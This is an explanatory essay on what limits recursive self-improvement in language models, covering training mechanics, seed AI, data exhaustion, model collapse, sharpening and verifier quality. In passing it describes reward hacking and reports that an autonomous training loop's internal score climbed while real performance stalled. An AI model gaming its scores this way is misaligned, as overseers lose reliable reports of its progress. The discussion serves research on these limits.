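# Bottlenecks to recursive self-improvement in large language models

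## What a language model would have to do to improve itself

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system produces a better version of itself, which then produces a better one still. The idea dates from the 1960s. Today the discussion mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models can already write software, help to discover algorithms and produce training text for other models. AI companies regularly replace their models with better ones, but people still choose the data, decide what counts as a good answer and pick which version to keep. A self-improving model would have to take over those jobs, and each new version would have to do them at least as well as the last.

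### Weights and how training changes them

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. Engineers can write the formula's structure, called the architecture, as a fairly short program. The model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers by which the formula multiplies the signals passing through it, and the same architecture with random weights produces gibberish.

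Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training finds them by gradient descent, which starts from a loss: a single number for how badly the model did on some examples. When the task is to predict text, the loss is high if the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next. Calculus then yields the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Moving every weight a little the other way lowers the loss:

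new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Suppose a toy model has a single weight, currently 1, and a loss of (weight − 3)². The gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, and the loss drops from 4 to 2.56. A real training run does this for billions of weights at once, on batch after batch of examples. The rule works without anyone, human or machine, understanding what a particular weight does. But it needs examples and a loss, and it will lower a badly chosen loss as efficiently as a good one.

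Developers apply gradient descent in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which already contains the correct answers. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Post-training covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example replies. According to *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI systems by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, added a reward model, which is a second network that learns to predict which replies people prefer, and reinforcement learning based on that network's scores.

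Reinforcement learning doesn't require example replies. The model makes several attempts at a task, something scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Apart from a rescaling step, these differences set how strongly the update pushes the weights toward or away from each attempt. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Because a model can train this way on text it wrote itself, reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate for self-improvement, but it still requires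 a source of scores and an occasional success to reward.

### The ultraintelligent machine and seed AI

I. J. Good made the original argument for a runaway loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His certainty was unwarranted, because a machine could be better than people at design and still find each successive design much harder than the last. His guess about how the machine would be built and trained has proved more accurate. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn through positive and negative reinforcement,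 with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child.

Good mostly had in mind machines that design other machines. The idea of a program that modifies itself owes more to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who coined the term "seed AI". Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a reference entry on the internet forum where much of this debate took place, defines the term more narrowly as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code, the human-readable instructions of a program, without human intervention. Yudkowsky's account of the early stages was quite modest, and it describes much of the work going on in 2026 fairly well. He wrote that a weak AI would understand only small parts of itself and would improve them against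 clear performance measures that the programmers supplied.

Yudkowsky made the case for speed later, in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), by comparing self-improvement to investing in bonds. If an investor spends the interest, the total return grows in a straight line, y = m × t, where t is time and m the rate, but if the interest buys more bonds, growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m × y, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own thinking would be reinvesting in the same way. Yudkowsky expected the process either to peter out quickly or to run far too fast for people to follow, with little chance of anything in between. One reader replied that m can take any value, so the equation alone doesn't show whether growth would be fast or slow. Another objected that the code of a working AI would probably be short and already well optimised, and that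 the mind itself would be a mass of coefficients that the AI might be unable to reorganise.

### Source code or compiled code

Seed AI needs distinct parts so that it can rewrite one, such as its memory system, without changing the rest. Gradient descent doesn't produce such parts in a language model because it keeps whatever lowers the loss, mixing knowledge and procedure in the same weights. Proving that a change in one place preserves some property elsewhere may be about as complicated as the network itself, and whether anyone can predict the effect of an edit is a separate research problem.

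A good reply to this objection is that the weights are more like compiled code than source code. Programmers write readable source code, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions that hardly anyone reads or edits. On this view, a model's real source is the code that defines its architecture, collects its data, runs its training and puts the finished network to use, prompts included. All of it is readable, and language models are good at writing that kind of code.

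The comparison between training a model and compiling a program seems right about what is readable but misleading about nearly everything else. Compiling a program takes little time or computing power, whereas training a leading model from scratch is slow and expensive, which limits how quickly a model could improve itself through repeated retraining. The same training code also produces a different model when run on different text, so the data are as much a part of the source as the code is. Accepting the reply removes the need to explain how a model could read its own weights, but not where the data, the scores and the computing power come from.

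People also disagree about how much improvement is possible. Sceptics point out that each further step in ability has tended to require multiplying the computing power, and they doubt that better code would change this pattern. Others argue that much better learning methods must be possible, because humans learn from far less text and use far less energy than any language model. This is a fair reason to think there is room for improvement, but it doesn't show how quickly a language model could find those methods or whether they would work on current neural networks.

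### Three things called self-improvement

The claim that a model "improved itself" can mean quite different things. In the most literal case, a model changes its own weights. It produces text or attempts tasks, some process selects among the results, and gradient descent trains the model on the selected ones. An early example is STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, trains on the reasoning that reached correct answers, and repeats the process. The improvement is stored in the weights and carries over to later tasks, but the method requires a way to tell which answers are correct.

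A system can also improve its harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code around a model whose weights stay fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps an archive of variants tested on coding benchmarks. It comes closer to seed AI than anything done to weights, because a harness is readable. Such edits vary widely in quality. SkillsBench tests reusable written procedures for agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that procedures written by humans raised pass rates on SkillsBench by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

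AI agents can also write the code for training a successor. This is Good's version, in which machines design machines. It is self-improvement only in a loose sense, since the agents' own weights may never change. Humans may also remain heavily involved. A company's agents could write every line of the training code while its researchers decide what to train, on what data and towards which goal. A headline figure for AI-written code is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability to improve its own performance by changing its weights.

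None of the three is automatically recursive. Liu and colleagues use the word "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and write one round roughly as

next version = improver(current version, feedback)

Self-improvement is recursive only if the improver itself gets better. A system may improve for many rounds with the same improver, but that is ordinary repeated optimisation, so higher task scores do not establish that the improver has improved. Chen and colleagues cite a diagnosis from industrial practice called "scientific amnesia", in which a model retains what it learned through successive training campaigns, but no knowledge accumulates about how to run the next one.

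The main distinction in the review of 1,250 papers is how improvement is judged. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, such as a proof checker. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or methods used to improve the system, with no fixed external standard. Nearly all of the papers study the bounded kind, mostly with an automatic signal and people auditing the results. The sample leans heavily towards 2026, a single annotator classified it, and it includes AI companies' internal work only if they published it. It is therefore decent evidence about the research literature but weaker evidence about the frontier.

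### One round, step by step

For a model that changes its own weights, a round consists of six jobs, and each can stop the process.

1. Find something to learn from. Pretraining relied on text that people had written. A model working alone must write its own tasks and examples, and the bottleneck is getting material that adds something; repeated training on model output can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.
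2. Attempt the tasks and score the attempts. Here the bottleneck is the verifier, meaning whatever judges whether an answer is right. Chen and colleagues rank verifiers from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of itself at the bottom, and observe that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows that ranking.
3. Change the weights. The update rule is simple, but all skills share the same numbers, so training on one can damage another.
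4. Predict what the change will do. A reliable forecast would save the cost of trying out bad changes. Without one, the system has to make each change and look.
5. Test the changed model and decide whether to keep it. The test has to resemble the work that matters, and it has to resist reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend.
6. Pay for the next round. Generating attempts, training and testing all use computing power, and a gain that costs ten times as much as the previous one may not be worth having.

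The jobs depend on one another. A faulty verifier in the second job puts wrong answers into the training data. If the same verifier also runs the test in the fifth job, a model that has learned those wrong answers appears to have improved.

### When the loop counts as closed

A reasonable test for calling such a loop closed has three conditions.

To improve itself, a model must do better on tasks that were used neither to train it nor to select it. If a system makes twenty variants of a model and keeps the one with the best score on a test, part of that variant's lead is luck, and measuring how much requires a fresh set of tasks.

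While the self-improvement loop runs, people cannot supply data such as new problems, rate the model's outputs or choose which version to continue from. They can build the starting model, any proof checker and the computers beforehand, since otherwise no model could qualify. This condition is separate from whether the improvement is bounded or open-ended. A model that trained itself on mathematics using a fixed proof checker could meet it even though its improvement would be bounded.

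For a model to keep improving itself substantially, the gains from each round must not shrink too quickly. If the first round adds 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points, however many rounds are run. An optimising compiler is an extreme case. It can compile its own source code to make itself faster, but a second pass gains almost nothing.

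A-Evolve-Training, which Chen and colleagues consider the closest published system to a closed loop, ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. Partway through, its internal measure of progress was reaching record highs while outside performance did not improve, and the system began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. This is impressive on the second condition, although people had specified the objective and the range of changes the system could try. On the third condition, a single final score cannot show whether the fourth round gained as much as the first.

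## How far the training data must come from humans

People wrote nearly all the text that models learn from in pretraining. They wrote it over decades and for their own reasons, so no one can produce another corpus like it on demand. If training a better model requires much more of this text, or better text than people can write, recursive self-improvement may stall at its first step.

### The human-simulator argument

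*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that runaway self-improvement ("FOOM" in forum slang) would at least slow down badly. The argument is that a human author chose each token the model predicts in pretraining, so the model learns to simulate human authors. A larger network can simulate a cleverer author, but pretraining doesn't reward it for writing better than the author of the page it is predicting. Given a mediocre essay, even a huge model would most likely continue it with mediocre writing, though it might portray the essay's author more exactly than any novelist could.

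Groups of people write Wikipedia articles and scientific papers through months of drafting, argument and correction. A large enough model could learn to produce text of that standard in one pass, which no human can do. The post's author accepts that this would be valuable but expects the improvement to reach a limit.

A model might be able to extrapolate beyond the people who wrote its training data. The post uses IQ as a rough scale, though its author admits that such numbers mean almost nothing at the top, and assumes that the computation needed to simulate a mind grows at least in proportion to its IQ. Human text becomes scarce as the writer's IQ approaches 160. A model might extend the pattern to 180 or 200, and the author generously allows 240. Some of the extrapolation is easy, since smarter writers make fewer mistakes and know more words. It is much harder to guess how a mind would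 solve problems that no writer in the data could solve, or what it would know if its teachers and colleagues had all been equally smart. Screenwriters face a similar problem when they write genius characters, most of whom are unconvincing.

Beyond 240, on this argument, the simulated authors have to write a new training set at least as large as the Internet, and developers have to pretrain on it. The estimate of the computation required uses the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which a model with more weights needs proportionally more text to make good use of them. Suppose each generation is k times as intelligent as the last and takes k times the computation to simulate. It needs k times as much text, and each word takes k times the computation to produce, so the total computation rises by a factor of k². Going from 100 to 240 would take 2.4 × 2.4, or about 5.8 times the computation needed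 to simulate the writing of the first Internet, which developers got almost free. Another step of the same size, to 576, would take about 33 times. If computers have become only k times faster in the meantime, each generation takes k times as long as the one before. The estimate excludes the physical experiments that simulated scientists would have to carry out before they could write honest papers about them.

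This depends heavily on hardware improving no faster than that. The author concedes that it would probably improve faster at first, by enough to make the extra computing cost irrelevant, and would slow down only as chips approached physical limits. The author also admits choosing the late-stage rate of progress partly because it gives an interesting result. Computing cost is therefore no obstacle to the first few rounds of self-improvement, which are the ones that matter for judging current systems. The argument's other claim, that there is no superhuman text to imitate, holds up better.

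### What text records and what a machine can check

Text contains a lot of information that its writers didn't make up. When a chemistry paper reports that a reaction yielded 62% of the possible product, that number was determined by the reaction. A model that predicted such numbers well would have learned some chemistry, and it could in principle learn more than any chemist knows, because it has been trained on all of their results. According to one reply to the post, the model has to predict what people experienced, which takes more than a model of the people. Predicting next year's social media posts very accurately would require better political science than anyone has.

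This seems right, and if so, human ability does not cap what a model can know. But a model may have learned a pattern that no chemist has noticed and still answer questions as a chemist would, because that is the kind of answer that usually follows such questions in its data. Further training might fix that. Text also records only what people have observed, so a model that learns from old measurements still depends on people, or on instruments it can operate, for new ones.

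Another reply is that nobody needs an Internet written by geniuses, because developers can build training data for one skill at a time, such as reasoning about probabilities, and push that skill well past the ordinary human level. The post answers that small datasets bring out abilities a model already has or add narrow ones, whereas making it more capable across the board has taken data on the scale of pretraining. This was a common observation in 2023, and the post didn't present it as proven. Critics also pointed out how little text a human needs. The post responds that humans inherit a great deal of specialised brain structure, and that a model learns by gradient descent however clever the characters it simulates. A simulated genius can reason brilliantly inside a reply, but the rule that updates the weights doesn't improve as a result. It might improve if the simulated genius were put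 to work designing a better one. Thousands of fast copies of a merely very good researcher could also look for learning methods that need less text. If they succeeded, the scaling laws for today's models would no longer apply.

The most damaging reply appears in the author's postscript. In mathematics, much of programming and simulated physical tasks, a machine can quickly check whether an answer is right. Suppose a model writes a thousand attempted proofs and a proof checker accepts three. Those three are correct however limited the mathematician the model was simulating, so a training set of accepted proofs is better than what the model normally writes, as if a stronger mathematician had written it. The author accepts that models in these fields might reach far superhuman levels on data they generate themselves, but suspects that the method won't extend to all of science and engineering,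 because checking whether research is correct and valuable takes so much longer.

With that proviso, the argument is sound, but it applies only to a model that does nothing but imitate human text. Human authors no longer set the limit once the model's training data is chosen by a criterion other than resemblance to human text. There is a separate dispute over whether such selection teaches a model anything new or only makes its best existing answers more reliable.

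### How much human text is left

This question is urgent because the supply of human text is limited. The usual estimate of that supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research group Epoch AI. They put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

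Villalobos and colleagues based the figure on the size of the web. Google's index holds roughly 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens. Most web text is repetitive or poor, so they assumed that developers could keep between 10% and 40% after removing duplicates. They then adjusted the estimate upwards, because training on the same text several times can be worth as much as training once on up to about five times as much fresh text. The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of that growth would bring them to about 330 trillion, hence the 2028 date.

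The date is less certain than the calculation makes it seem. In 2022, the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They assumed that good data meant books, papers and a limited amount of web text, but later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated collections. The stock also runs out sooner if developers train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. It lasts until 2027 at five times the usual ratio of text to weights, and only until 2025 at a hundred times that ratio.

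There seems to be no newer estimate of comparable detail. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, still cites the window of 2026 to 2032. It also notes that leading researchers have publicly declared the supply of good text exhausted, while the largest training sets with published sizes hold tens of trillions of tokens. These two points are fairly consistent, because 10% to 40% of 510 trillion is only about 50 to 200 trillion distinct tokens before counting repeated use, and tens of trillions is already a large share of that. Outsiders cannot tell how large a share the latest models have used, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the size of their training sets.

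The shortage is of public text of decent quality. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, roughly as much as the whole usable stock, but much of that is in private messages and on closed platforms. Exhausting the public stock wouldn't stop progress at once, because developers could keep enlarging models on a fixed dataset. Villalobos and colleagues expected this to bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before levelling off.

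### Synthetic data in pretraining

The obvious substitute for human text is synthetic data, text that a model writes for training. In 2024, Stanford HAI's AI Index reported research in which models degraded when synthetic data replaced real data. The 2025 edition reported that keeping the real data avoids this, but that adding synthetic data doesn't reliably improve the model. The 2026 edition still found no definitive evidence that synthetic text can make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining.

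The 2026 report's one encouraging result is that mixing real and synthetic text can speed up pretraining, sometimes by a factor of five to ten, although the finished model is no better than one trained on real text alone. This lowers computing costs but is less useful for self-improvement, since it makes each round faster without making the next model more capable. Purely synthetic training has worked for small models and for narrow tasks such as classification or code generation. The SYNTHLLM models, which learned from synthetic text alone, score well for models of this kind but remain behind the leading systems on major benchmarks.

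Better selection of existing text may help more than adding text. OLMo 3.1 Think matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with 32 billion weights, nearly 90 times fewer, which Stanford HAI attributes to pruning, removal of duplicates and careful curation. Models can do much of this work, so a self-improving system could plausibly take it on without new human writing, but there is a limit to how much a collection can be cleaned up.

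### Model collapse in a bell curve

The opposite danger is model collapse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical survey, follows a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues in describing it as a process in which models gradually forget the real distribution of the data. The cause is easiest to see in a model far simpler than a neural network.

A bell curve has two settings, its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose we draw 100 samples from one and fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the settings that make those samples most probable. The new mean is the average of the samples, and the new variance is their average squared distance from that average. We then discard the samples, draw 100 from the new curve, and fit again.

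The fitted variance comes out slightly too small. Measured from the true mean, the samples would have the right variance on average. But the fit has to measure from their own average, which drifts a little towards wherever the samples happened to fall, and it loses exactly the square of that drift. With n samples the expected result is

expected new variance = old variance × (1 − 1/n)

With 100 samples, each generation keeps an average of 99% of the variance. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37% of the original. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and the median run ends with only about 13%. Correcting the variance formula for its known bias would keep the average constant, but the variance in a typical run would still fall to about 36%, because random errors multiply from one generation to the next and nothing reverses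 them.

Suppose instead that each generation keeps every earlier sample and adds 100 new ones. By generation k, the newest batch is 1/k of the pool, so it moves the pool's average only 1/k as far, and the variance lost is 1/k² as large. The losses are 1/100, 1/400, 1/900, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64, so the total loss never exceeds about 1.64%.

| Generation | Variance left if new samples replace old ones | Variance left if all samples accumulate |
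|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

Rare information disappears in a similar way. If one sentence in a hundred mentions a particular fact, a random sample of 100 sentences will miss it about 37% of the time. A model that only counted sentences would then give the fact a probability of zero, and later models trained on its output could not recover it. Language models generalise, so their losses are less abrupt, and they train on trillions of tokens, but collapse still appears first in uncommon knowledge.

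Experiments with real generative models agree with the bell-curve result. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) examined chains of models in which each model generated synthetic data for the next by random sampling. Collapse here meant that error on real test data grew without limit, and it no longer occurred once synthetic data accumulated alongside the original real data. The experiments didn't include fresh real data in each round or people filtering the output, both of which are common in practice and ought to help. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also traces collapse to a progressive loss of information about the real data. It lists the same remedy and a second one, regularly adding real data.

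*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that accumulation fills the training pool with synthetic text, and the final model performs worse than one trained only on the real data. An alternative is to keep the real data and add synthetic data only from the latest model, which avoids collapse as long as the synthetic share is small.

Collapse is a real effect, but it has a fairly easy remedy and is not inevitable when AI is trained on AI output. Still, the best result in the right-hand column of the table is almost no loss, and no entry exceeds 100%.

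### Zenil's theorem

The strongest theoretical claim against self-training is due to Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*. His set-up is a chain of models in which each learns from a mixture:

training mix = α × outside data + (1 − α) × the current model's own output

If α is zero, every model learns only from its predecessor. Zenil shows that diversity then falls in expectation, because each model is trained on a finite sample. In a simple version with a fixed set of symbols and N samples, the expected loss is 1/N of the diversity per generation. When N is 100, that is 1%, the same as for the bell curve. The model's average also drifts in a random walk, as the small errors of each generation add up. Outside data limits this drift by pulling each model part of the way back towards the real distribution.

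The first version of the paper extended this too broadly, to any system in which α fades towards zero, on the grounds that a self-improving AI would rely less and less on outside data. Ignoring sampling error, each round multiplies the distance from the real distribution by 1 − α. The distance still goes to zero if α runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because those fractions add up without limit. If α runs 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it fades too fast, and half of the original distance remains. In Zenil's revised version, the model avoids collapse if the values of α add up to infinity and the samples grow fast enough for outside data to outweigh the sampling noise.

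Ordinary training doesn't meet the condition for collapse. Developers can still reuse the human text that trained earlier models, and synthetic text hasn't displaced it. The share of outside data can fall unintentionally because newly collected web pages contain more and more model output, but a developer who notices can go back to older collections. Zenil also counts as outside signal anything that gives a verdict independent of the model, such as proof checkers, software tests, the rules of a game and laboratory measurements. A model that learns by submitting proofs to a checker would therefore fall outside the theorem even if it never saw another human sentence. Zenil makes this point and distinguishes autonomy from isolation, since a very capable system might need little human supervision precisely because it was good at running experiments.

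The theorem does cover a model that generates its own data and either judges it or has a closely related model judge it. Zenil offers tentative evidence on related models. He had 26 versions of open language models predict streams of digits and compared each with an ideal predictor. The models' departures from the ideal were more strongly correlated within a family (0.47) than between families (0.29). This is weak evidence, because he chose the test after another had shown no family effect, and because digit streams are very different from ordinary text. But it fits the worry that a judge will accept the writer's mistakes if it makes the same ones.

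When enough outside data keeps arriving, the chain of models converges on the real distribution instead of collapsing. If that data is human text, the result is again the human simulator, a model that imitates human text perfectly. Avoiding collapse therefore falls far short of improvement, which has to come from a process that selects some outputs over others.

A related objection appeals to the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. It implies that processing can't give a model more information about the world than its data and background knowledge already held. This is true, but a model with limited computing time may not have extracted all of that information, as a small example in Zenil's revision shows. The task is to find the position of a single 1 in a list of eight entries that are otherwise zeros. The whole list holds three bits of information about the position,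 but a program that has time to read only four entries gets two bits on average. With more time, it gets the third bit from the same data. Similarly, proving a theorem can tell people something they didn't know, even though the axioms already implied it. A model could spend a very long time working out what existing text implies before it needed new facts, though it would eventually need them for any question that existing text doesn't settle.

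An outside signal also doesn't guarantee progress. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes models from the Qwen-2.5 family that trained on their own attempts at competitive programming problems, with an automatic grader marking each program right or wrong. Performance rose and then collapsed in both the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight models, even though they had the outside signal that Zenil's theorem requires. The same pattern appeared on problems in a different programming language. The experiments used only one model family and one fairly basic reinforcement learning method, and the paper doesn't claim that others would behave the same way.

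### What people still supply in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no example replies, so some of the human work has moved from writing them to choosing tasks and supplying a way to mark attempts at each one, such as a correct answer or a set of tests. Where no automatic check exists, as with legal advice or an essay, developers can have another model mark the reply against a rubric, or list of criteria, but people who know the subject have to decide what belongs on the list. Demonstrations still matter too, because a few worked examples may give a model its first successes on a hard problem.

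Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, treats this dependence as more than a passing stage. The "bitter lesson" is a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who argued that general methods which use more computing power eventually beat systems built around researchers' own knowledge. Many people regard language models as the best example. Rogers points out that the lesson covers the knowledge of a system's designers but not that of the people who made its training data. Sutton's favourite examples were chess and Go, where a program can generate unlimited games and the rules decide who won. Language models learn from text that people had to write. Sutton has since called them "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

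Rogers points to several signs that developers still value human knowledge. OpenAI had exclusive access to data from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which it reported results. Researchers now routinely choose pretraining data by testing which mixtures raise scores on particular benchmarks. She compares this to the old practice of writing rules by hand, with a few hundred examples in place of each rule. She also cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that reinforcement learning in post-training takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining did.

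This is good evidence that expert problems are worth buying, but weaker evidence that they are necessary. A company will buy them if they are the quickest way to a higher score, even if it could get there more slowly without them. Rogers notes that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better on FrontierMath without privileged access, although she is reluctant to take the results of closed systems at face value.

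Rogers argues that synthetic text can teach form but can't supply content. A model can write endless examples of what a summary looks like, but the facts in the summaries have to keep coming from people. She limits this claim to areas where human knowledge itself is a large part of what the model has to learn, as opposed to physics or abstract logic. The limit is needed because in mathematics and code, a checked proof or a working program can be new content that nobody wrote. Within the areas she covers, she seems to be right. How a profession works, what a phrase has come to mean, or how a small community lives can't be derived from axioms, and all of it keeps changing. Much of this knowledge is also rare in text, so careless self-training would lose it first.

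A self-improvement loop is still closed if a developer commissions ten thousand problems from experts, with a marking scheme for each, before the first round, but not if the experts must write harder problems each time the model masters the old ones.

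## What a model can learn from its own answers and tasks

Suppose a developer gives a model ten thousand maths problems but no answers. The model attempts each problem fifty times, an automatic rule picks one attempt per problem, and the model trains on the selected attempts. Its test scores often rise, even though the training adds no new facts about the world.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can improve by training on its own answers. A model may have "hidden knowledge", meaning that it may be able to recognise a good answer that it rarely produces. Training on selected answers adds no knowledge but makes the model produce good answers more often, which the paper calls sharpening.

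### Sharpening

A language model can have hidden knowledge because it writes one token at a time. In a two-token reply, for example, the first token might be A with a probability of 60% or B with a probability of 40%. After A, ten tokens are equally likely to come next, so each complete reply that starts with A has a probability of 6%. After B, one token has a probability of 90%, so that reply has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, starts with A and misses the most likely reply. Real replies run to hundreds of tokens, and finding the most likely one can take an impractical amount of searching, whereas computing the probability of an existing reply takes a single pass through the model.

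A self-reward is any score for a reply that the model computes without outside help, such as its confidence or the mark it gives when asked to grade the reply. Sharpening means training the model towards replies with a high self-reward. For their theorems, Huang, Block and colleagues use the simplest self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole reply. They call a new model (ε, δ)-sharpened if

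P[new model gives the original's likeliest reply with probability at least 1 − δ] ≥ 1 − ε

where the outer probability is over prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the new model must give the original's likeliest reply at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. Getting that reply's probability above one half is enough in practice, because greedy decoding is then certain to find it.

The cost depends on how often the original model already produces its likeliest reply. The theory measures this with a coverage coefficient:

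C = average over prompts of 1 ÷ (probability of the likeliest reply)

If the probability is 1/2 on half the prompts and 1/1,000 on the rest, C is (2 + 1,000) ÷ 2 = 501, and nearly all of it comes from the difficult prompts. In the worst case, any method that only samples replies and computes their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C/ε². A very simple method, which samples many replies per prompt, keeps the most likely one and fine-tunes on it, comes close to this minimum. A reinforcement learning method that deliberately explores unusual replies can avoid the dependence on C, but the proof assumes that the models have a convenient mathematical structure, and the worked example is far simpler than a real language model.

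These guarantees concern the most likely reply, which may be wrong. Reinforcement learning on this self-reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, raises every reply's probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose there are two possible replies, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. When β is 0.25, the power is 5 and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. This is a large improvement if the first reply is right, but if the second is right, the model now gives the right reply only 12% of the time.

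In experiments, more likely replies did tend to be better. Huang, Block and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each question and trained the model on the most likely one. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, accuracy rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by only 2% on the easier GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, give or take 6. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. Short replies are also more likely than long ones, so choosing the most likely reply sometimes selected one that skipped the reasoning, which lowered accuracy. Two other self-rewards, probability adjusted for length and agreement with the majority of the model's answers, generally did better.

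### Is judging easier than answering?

Sharpening helps only if the model judges answers better than it writes them. There is reason to expect this in general, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on FLAN-T5, a family of fairly small and old models. Each model wrote sentences that had to include certain words, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw, and people marked the results. The same model then judged whether each sentence used the words correctly. The model with 780 million weights wrote a good sentence 27% of the time and judged correctly 42% of the time. The figures were 39% and 54% for the model with 3 billion weights, and 60% and 66% for the one with 11 billion.

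The comparison is less impressive because the judge only had to answer yes or no. About 73% of the smallest model's sentences were bad, so a judge that always answered no would have scored about 73%. But accuracy is the wrong measure for a judge that selects training data, because it only needs to accept a larger share of good answers than of bad ones. A judge that accepted 90% of the good sentences and 76% of the bad ones would also score 42% here, and training on the sentences it accepted would help slightly.

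Pang and colleagues also let a model judge its own answer to a reasoning question and try again if it judged the answer wrong. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 57.2% on logical deduction with three objects, but fell from 13.7% to 10.6% on a task that required tracking five objects as they changed places. They then used the model's judgments as the only reward in reinforcement learning, and average accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 31.2% to 37.1%. So a model's judgments of its own answers can be a useful but weak and uneven training signal.

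The gap between judging and answering also depends on the subject. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) expect the gap to be large in mathematics, very small in correcting grammar and possibly reversed in healthcare, where judging advice may be harder than giving it.

Self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on this gap. The model writes several replies to a prompt and scores them itself. It then trains to prefer the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one, and the updated model writes and scores the next batch. The judge can improve along with the writer, but its mistakes can grow too. If it overrates long replies, training produces longer replies, and nothing in the loop reveals the problem. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) say they did not train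 a judge on its own scores because doing so risks reinforcing its biases.

### How the verifier sets a ceiling

A simple calculation shows how much a mediocre verifier can do. Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right, and its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 27 right ones (90% of 30) and 14 wrong ones (20% of 70). If the model trains on the accepted answers until it reproduces that mixture, it will be right 27 times out of 41, or about 66% of the time. In terms of odds,

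new odds of being right = old odds × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

The ratio here is 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5. The odds of a right answer start at 30 to 70, and each round multiplies them by 4.5, so accuracy rises from 30% to 66%, then 90%, then 97.5%. If the verifier instead accepts 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the ratio is 2/3, and accuracy falls to 22% after one round and 11% after three.

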